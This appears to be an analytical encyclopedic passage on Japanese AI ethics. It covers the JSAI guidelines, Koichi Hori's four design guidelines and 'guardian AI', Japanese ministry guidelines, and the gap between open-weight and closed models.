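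The guidelines apply only to JSAI members and contain no penalties or complaints procedure. The preamble asks members to try to act on them, whereas the draft had asked members to pledge to obey them. The guidelines therefore lack Tutiya's meta-clause, unless one counts article 9, which at least extends the code beyond JSAI members.

Several people asked in 2017 whether the guidelines would restrict research. Matsuo said that they would not and that JSAI was a free place. Takeda explained that the board had changed "should" to "endeavour to" because it wanted to avoid creating obligations. Nishida did not think it quite right for the guidelines to impose no constraint at all. He distinguished institutional constraints from those in a researcher's own mind, and thought it wrong for researchers to care only about publishing papers or making money.

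Takeda's description does not fit every article. Members "must" respect the law and have a "duty" to handle personal data properly, but the law already requires this. The "must" that adds most to the law is in article 7, which requires members to warn society about potential dangers of AI they have developed, though they judge for themselves whether a danger is serious enough for a warning.

### The committee since 2017

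The committee continued to hold public sessions, including one in 2019 on whether AI research is free and one in 2022 on AI, creativity and copyright. It created the AI ELSI Award in 2019, named after the ethical, legal and social issues that AI raises. The call for the third round opened in January 2025, and the committee posted its report on the selection in May 2026.

On 25 April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, JSAI posted a message on large generative models, which produce text or images on request. On 13 June 2026, it posted a set of proposals for its 40th anniversary. It did not announce either as a revision of the guidelines.

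The guidelines' closing clause requires a committee meeting and the board's approval for any reinterpretation or revision. The ethics committee's notices from August 2021 to June 2026 do not mention a revision, and its website menu includes a page on the guidelines. The 2017 text, including article 9, therefore appears to still be in force.

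## His views on AI risk, guidelines and responsibility

Hori's views on AI risk start from a distinction between AI as a substitute for a person and AI as an amplifier of what people can do. A substitute takes over a whole task, as a Go-playing program replaces a human player, while an amplifier is used within a human activity, like the creativity support systems Hori built. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?* (2016), Hori argued that AI should be an amplifier and that citizens should choose which amplifiers to use. Hiroshi Nakagawa, a researcher at RIKEN, described the same contrast in 2019 as the basic viewpoint of a book by the journalist John Markoff.

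Hori had long treated his own systems as mere tools, and none of their users had ever asked him an ethical question about them. By 2016, however, he thought that amplifiers like these might cause more serious problems than machines that replace people. If a machine replaces a cashier and charges the wrong price, the mistake is clearly the machine's. If software influences which symptoms a doctor notices and which treatments she considers, it is much harder to tell which part of a bad decision was hers. In his 2018 article on AI that nobody recognises as AI, Hori noted that people also worry less about amplifiers because they look like helpful tools.

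He had begun to write about design principles a year before the essay. In *How should we advance the research and development of AI*, Hori (2015) asked how researchers should proceed given the possibility of a technological singularity, the point at which machines surpass people in every ability. He set aside whether it will ever come. His 2018 article cites this work for the demands that AI be transparent, explainable and controllable.

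### Four guidelines

Hori gave a draft of the 2016 essay to an expert conference on AI policy convened by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). In it he proposes four guidelines for how developers build AI, which he preferred to rules that put ethics directly into a machine. Honesty, for example, would have to come from many small systems and people working together, so requiring each program to be honest would achieve little.

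The first guideline is transparency. Black boxes make faults harder to fix and tampering harder to detect. Open-source software is very transparent because anyone can check it, but at a minimum Hori required only that a system's working principles be known. He considered AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional Go player, transparent enough for a board game. Its code is not open, but researchers know that it studies past games and finds new tactics through deep learning.

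Hori imagines a networked toilet that compares its user's data with the health records of a huge number of people and suddenly announces that the user will die in a month. It cannot explain why or tell the user how to avoid it. Publishing the source code would not help, because the prediction comes from patterns in the data.

He therefore adds accountability, meaning that AI should be able to explain what it says and does. He allows exceptions, such as a collision-avoidance system in a car or aircraft, which has no time to explain itself in an emergency. The explanations should instead come when engineers design the system and when investigators analyse an accident, and everyone should be able to read them.

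Such an analysis needs a record of what happened, so the third guideline is traceability. Small networked devices may not have enough memory to store their own history, so Hori suggests adding separate components that only record what the others do.

He considers controllability the most important of the four. He writes that, as an engineer, he finds it hard to believe that any engineer could accept an uncontrollable machine. But AI can change itself by learning, and many AI systems connected in a network can produce results that nobody predicted. He doubts that people could control all these systems directly.

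### Guardian AI and the seventeen anxieties

Hori proposes "guardian AI" that monitors other systems and adjusts the connections between them to prevent harm. He writes that only AI can guard humans from the threats AI may cause. Because people disagree about what counts as harm, he thinks each person should be able to customise their own guardian. He compares guardian AI to a more intelligent and complex form of antivirus software.

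The comparison makes the idea easier to picture but leaves out two difficulties. Antivirus software runs on its owner's computer with the owner's permission, while a guardian would often need access to systems that belong to a hospital, a shop or a neighbour. Personal guardians could also conflict. If one resident wants drone deliveries and another wants no cameras overhead, their guardians cannot both succeed, and someone has to decide between them.

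The essay also lists 17 anxieties about AI, from human extinction to how often systems will fail, and gives a tentative answer to each. Four of them matter most here:

- **Extinction.** Hori had heard that quite a few people would accept human extinction through AI as natural evolution. He disagrees, because AI is an invention and it is natural for humans to seek survival. He adds that humanity might survive an environmental crisis only if AI augments it, and that how much augmentation is acceptable will be controversial.
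- **Jobs.** Employers eliminate jobs, he writes, not AI. Workers can oppose such employers legally, start their own businesses or show that they are better than AI. He thinks the last is easiest, since a person using open AI tools will outperform AI alone.
- **Weapons.** He neither accepts nor rejects military AI as a whole, and wants international forums to discuss it. Politicians had told him that AI weapons could save soldiers' lives, and he asks about the people in "enemy" countries whom the weapons might kill.
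- **Responsibility.** When many AI systems are embedded in society, no individual person or machine can bear the responsibility for an accident. It should be shared among the elements involved, which requires transparency and traceability.

His answer on jobs is the weakest. Even if a worker with AI always outperforms AI alone, an employer may need only one such worker where it once needed five. The answer also depends on people continuing to add something to the machine's work, which Hori assumes without giving evidence.

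### Adviser to a ministry

In his essay, Hori admits that he is uncomfortable with his government role. He reasons that if AI should be whatever people want, citizens and not governments have the right to decide its ethics and guidelines. He writes that he could have told the conference that it was meaningless, "but I am not so brave". He decided to contribute as a citizen as well as a researcher.

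Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had been studying the subject since February 2015, according to a briefing by the secretariat of the Conference toward AI Network Society. In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. For that discussion, the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* set out eight principles, including privacy, ethics and accountability. The expert conference began that October under Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. Hori was technical adviser to its subcommittee on development principles, according to his slides *AI 研究者の視点から* ("From an AI Researcher's Viewpoint"). In the slides he calls for rethinking the concept of responsibility and redesigning society, and ends by asking for a discussion from the viewpoint of citizens.

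In his slides of 31 October 2016, Hori raised two doubts about the project. It might be too late for guidelines to matter because large American companies were already far ahead, and it was unclear who should follow the guidelines, when and how. He answered that people would prefer AI built to the guidelines, so it would survive in the market and its makers would profit. This works only if buyers can tell which products comply. But Hori expected most AI to be hidden inside other things, so buyers would need inspectors or labels, which he did not propose.

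The conference published its draft guidelines on 28 July 2017 in *報告書2017* (Report 2017). They contain nine principles, the earlier eight plus one on making systems work together. They are explicitly non-binding and are meant to avoid burdening developers excessively. They exclude work in closed settings such as laboratories and apply only once developers connect a system to a network. The table compares them with Hori's four guidelines.

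| Hori, 2016 | Conference draft, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Transparency: known working principles at least, open source at best | Inputs and outputs that can be verified and decisions that can be explained, within reason, with no expectation that developers disclose algorithms, source code or training data |
| Accountability: AI can explain what it says and does | Developers inform users and others affected, and listen to them |
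| Traceability: a record of what happened | No separate principle |
| Controllability: human control, with AI to watch other AI | Effective supervision by humans or other trustworthy AI, as far as is reasonably possible |

The closest match is in the last row. The report also calls for research on technology that lets one AI monitor and warn another, or stop, disconnect and repair it, an idea very similar to guardian AI. Hori may well have influenced this, given his post, but the conference issued the draft jointly, and controllability was already among the eight principles before he spoke.

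The draft also eases the conflict between his post and his belief that citizens should decide, because it is voluntary: developers can ignore it, and citizens can still want something else. But several of his answers require more than voluntary texts. He expects the law on privacy, rights and responsibility to change, and only a state can change it.

A year later the Conference toward AI Network Society turned to guidance for people who use AI. Its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) stated that guidance for developers alone was not enough, because a system can keep changing as it learns in use. In April 2024 MIC and the economy ministry merged the 2017 draft and later documents into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. These keep transparency and accountability among their ten principles, and place traceability under accountability and human control under safety.

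Japan passed an AI law in 2025, and the government has drafted a code on transparency and intellectual property for generative AI. The code would let companies either comply or explain why they do not. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that it was unclear what would count as an adequate explanation.

### Why guidelines are not enough

Hori's 2018 article, which MIC published in its own journal, argues that guidelines could not solve the problem even if every developer followed them. The argument runs as follows:

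1. AI will be embedded everywhere in society, mostly out of sight, and connected in networks.
2. Systems that are each sound can still cause harm when they interact, so rules for developing each one cannot prevent all harm.
3. As people come to act through these systems, the line between what a person does and what a machine does blurs.
4. Free will, responsibility and rights depend on that line, so these concepts will change too.
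5. Society therefore needs ways of sharing out responsibility among people, machines and data.
6. To share it out, someone has to be able to observe what each of them did, which places new demands on the design of AI.

Hori illustrates the third step with an everyday example, the weather forecast. Japanese forecasters speak of the movement of rain clouds "predicted by the computer". Most people he asked saw nothing odd in this phrase, but he would rather forecasters said that people had predicted the movement using a computer. When a forecast fails today, investigators can still find out whether the forecaster, the program or the data was at fault. He expects this to become harder as AI spreads.

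His main example is a refrigerator. A customer buys one and agrees to let a health service use information about its contents. The service's programs work out how the customer's diet could improve. The company suspects that a person with bad eating habits will ignore advice, so it arranges with a food retailer to influence the customer's shopping instead. If the programs calculate that the customer needs more spinach, an advertisement for spinach appears in the supermarket that only this customer can see. The customer feels like eating spinach and buys some.

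Now suppose the service makes the customer ill, although everyone involved meant well. The company never told the customer what to eat, and the customer seemed to choose freely. It is hard to prove that the service caused one person's illness, but Hori asks what would follow if statistics showed that its users fell ill significantly more often than other people. Two years earlier, he had defined his own dignity as deciding for himself what to do, and it is unclear whether the customer is still making such decisions independently.

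Hori admits that the example is contrived, and it does not really support his second step. The customer agreed to a health service, not to secret advertising, so a rule on transparency or respect for personal autonomy could forbid the scheme. A stronger case would involve two services that are each open and safe. One might reduce the salt in a patient's meals while the other adjusts the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and if they share no information, the patient could faint. The refrigerator example better illustrates the fourth step, because it shows a choice that is neither clearly free nor clearly forced.

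### The liquefaction of social concepts

Hori calls the change in the fourth step "liquefaction". A concept liquefies when its boundary is no longer fixed, the range of things it covers becomes fluid, and it can mix with other liquefied concepts. He took the word partly from his own work on knowledge liquidization and partly from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who had described modern society as liquid. His list includes these concepts:

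| Concept | How it might spread or blur |
|---|---|
| Tool | From a hammer or piano to a program that composes music by itself |
| A being that others can wrong | From dolls and pets to robots and humans |
| The self that acts morally | A person combined with a machine |
| Free will | From a person acting out of duty to choices that arise from unnoticed nudges |
| Explanation | From reasons for a free act to reasons found afterwards, and acts nobody can explain |

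The list also includes responsibility and rights, since both depend on who or what counts as a self. For a general audience, Hori suggests imagining a society in which the Paralympics are the main event and the Olympics secondary. He argues that nobody is complete without tools, and that people who wear an artificial leg come to feel it as part of their body. He sees something similar in young people who cannot find their way without a smartphone.

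Hori also uses the example of the artificial leg to qualify his second guideline. If a long jumper with an artificial leg beats jumpers without one, officials who care about fairness will want to know how much of the distance was due to the leg. Hori writes that asking AI to explain its own actions may be like asking the leg to explain its part in the jump. Someone outside has to measure the athlete and the leg with sensors.

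This is less of a departure than it seems from his 2016 position that AI should explain itself, because his traceability guideline already proposed separate components to observe the others. The comparison also conflates two kinds of explanation. The toilet's user wants to know why it predicts a death, which is a question about the toilet's own output. A leg has no output of that kind, and the officials' question about the jump is how much each contributor added to a joint result. A machine that can explain its own output well might not help answer that question.

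Sensors may not settle the shares of responsibility either. The athlete's jump requires both the athlete and the leg, so removing either takes away the whole distance. In the refrigerator case, the illness likewise depends on the data, the inference, the advertisement and the purchase. A complete record would show what each contributed, but people would still have to decide who should pay. Courts already divide liability among several people. Hori's proposal would also give machines and data a share, but he does not explain how a data set could compensate anyone. Insurance is one possibility, and in 2016 he expected it to change along with responsibility.

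In a note to the article, Hori separates the explainability of an AI system from accountability for what people do when they use AI or are guided by it. He refers readers to *Accountability in AI*, a discussion paper he wrote with Jason Millar, Brent Barron and three others for a G7 conference in Montreal on 6 December 2018. The paper, a joint effort by Canada and Japan, deals with accountability and public trust.

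### Who watches the observers

Hori raises two objections to his own idea of an observing system. The observers are themselves AI, so they need their own observers, and so on without end. The authorities could also use a badly designed system to monitor the public.

He replies that no system should be above the others. Many systems would observe and act on one another, and together they would keep returning to a balance that is good for society. Nobody could design this centrally, so he proposes releasing many kinds of "grass-roots AI networks" into society, which would work the way communities of people do.

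This deals with the endless chain, since systems that check each other need no top level. It also reduces the danger of surveillance by one authority, though many private networks could still collect a great deal about people. The main weakness is that Hori promises a balance but gives no reason to expect a good outcome. He argues in his second step that sound systems can interact harmfully, and adding networks adds interactions. He acknowledges that the article offers no concrete design for either the institutions or the AI systems.

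### Open technology and the giant firms

The grass-roots networks also have to exist in a market that large companies dominate. In the 2016 essay, Hori quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argued that an open free market offers the best chance of AI that reflects human values. Hori would like to agree, but doubts that the market is open when a few giant firms control so much of it. He proposes supplying open technology that citizens can use freely. This proposal is partly circular, because open technology is supposed to keep the market open but needs an open market to spread.

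He thought it feasible because AI was simpler than people imagined and university researchers knew almost everything about it. The giants' advantages were their data and their ability to build huge systems from simple techniques. He hoped that networks of grass-roots technology could eventually match them.

Ten years later, open technology is close behind. The best measure covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the trained parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.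 Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Raschka points out that the true gap may be larger, since companies may have stronger unreleased models.

Hori was therefore right that open models could nearly keep up, but these two came from companies rather than grass-roots networks. One of those companies is Amazon, the kind of large company he had in mind. Citizens can use and adapt such models, but they depend on companies continuing to publish them. Published weights also fall short of his ideal of transparency, because they do not reveal the training data or explain why a model gives a particular answer.

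Hori argues in his essay that open technology is the best protection against terrorists, because it makes abuse predictable and lets others build defences. This holds if the defenders are faster, but the essay treats one risk of openness lightly. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a dangerous ability discovered after release stays available to everyone, including the people the guardians are meant to stop.
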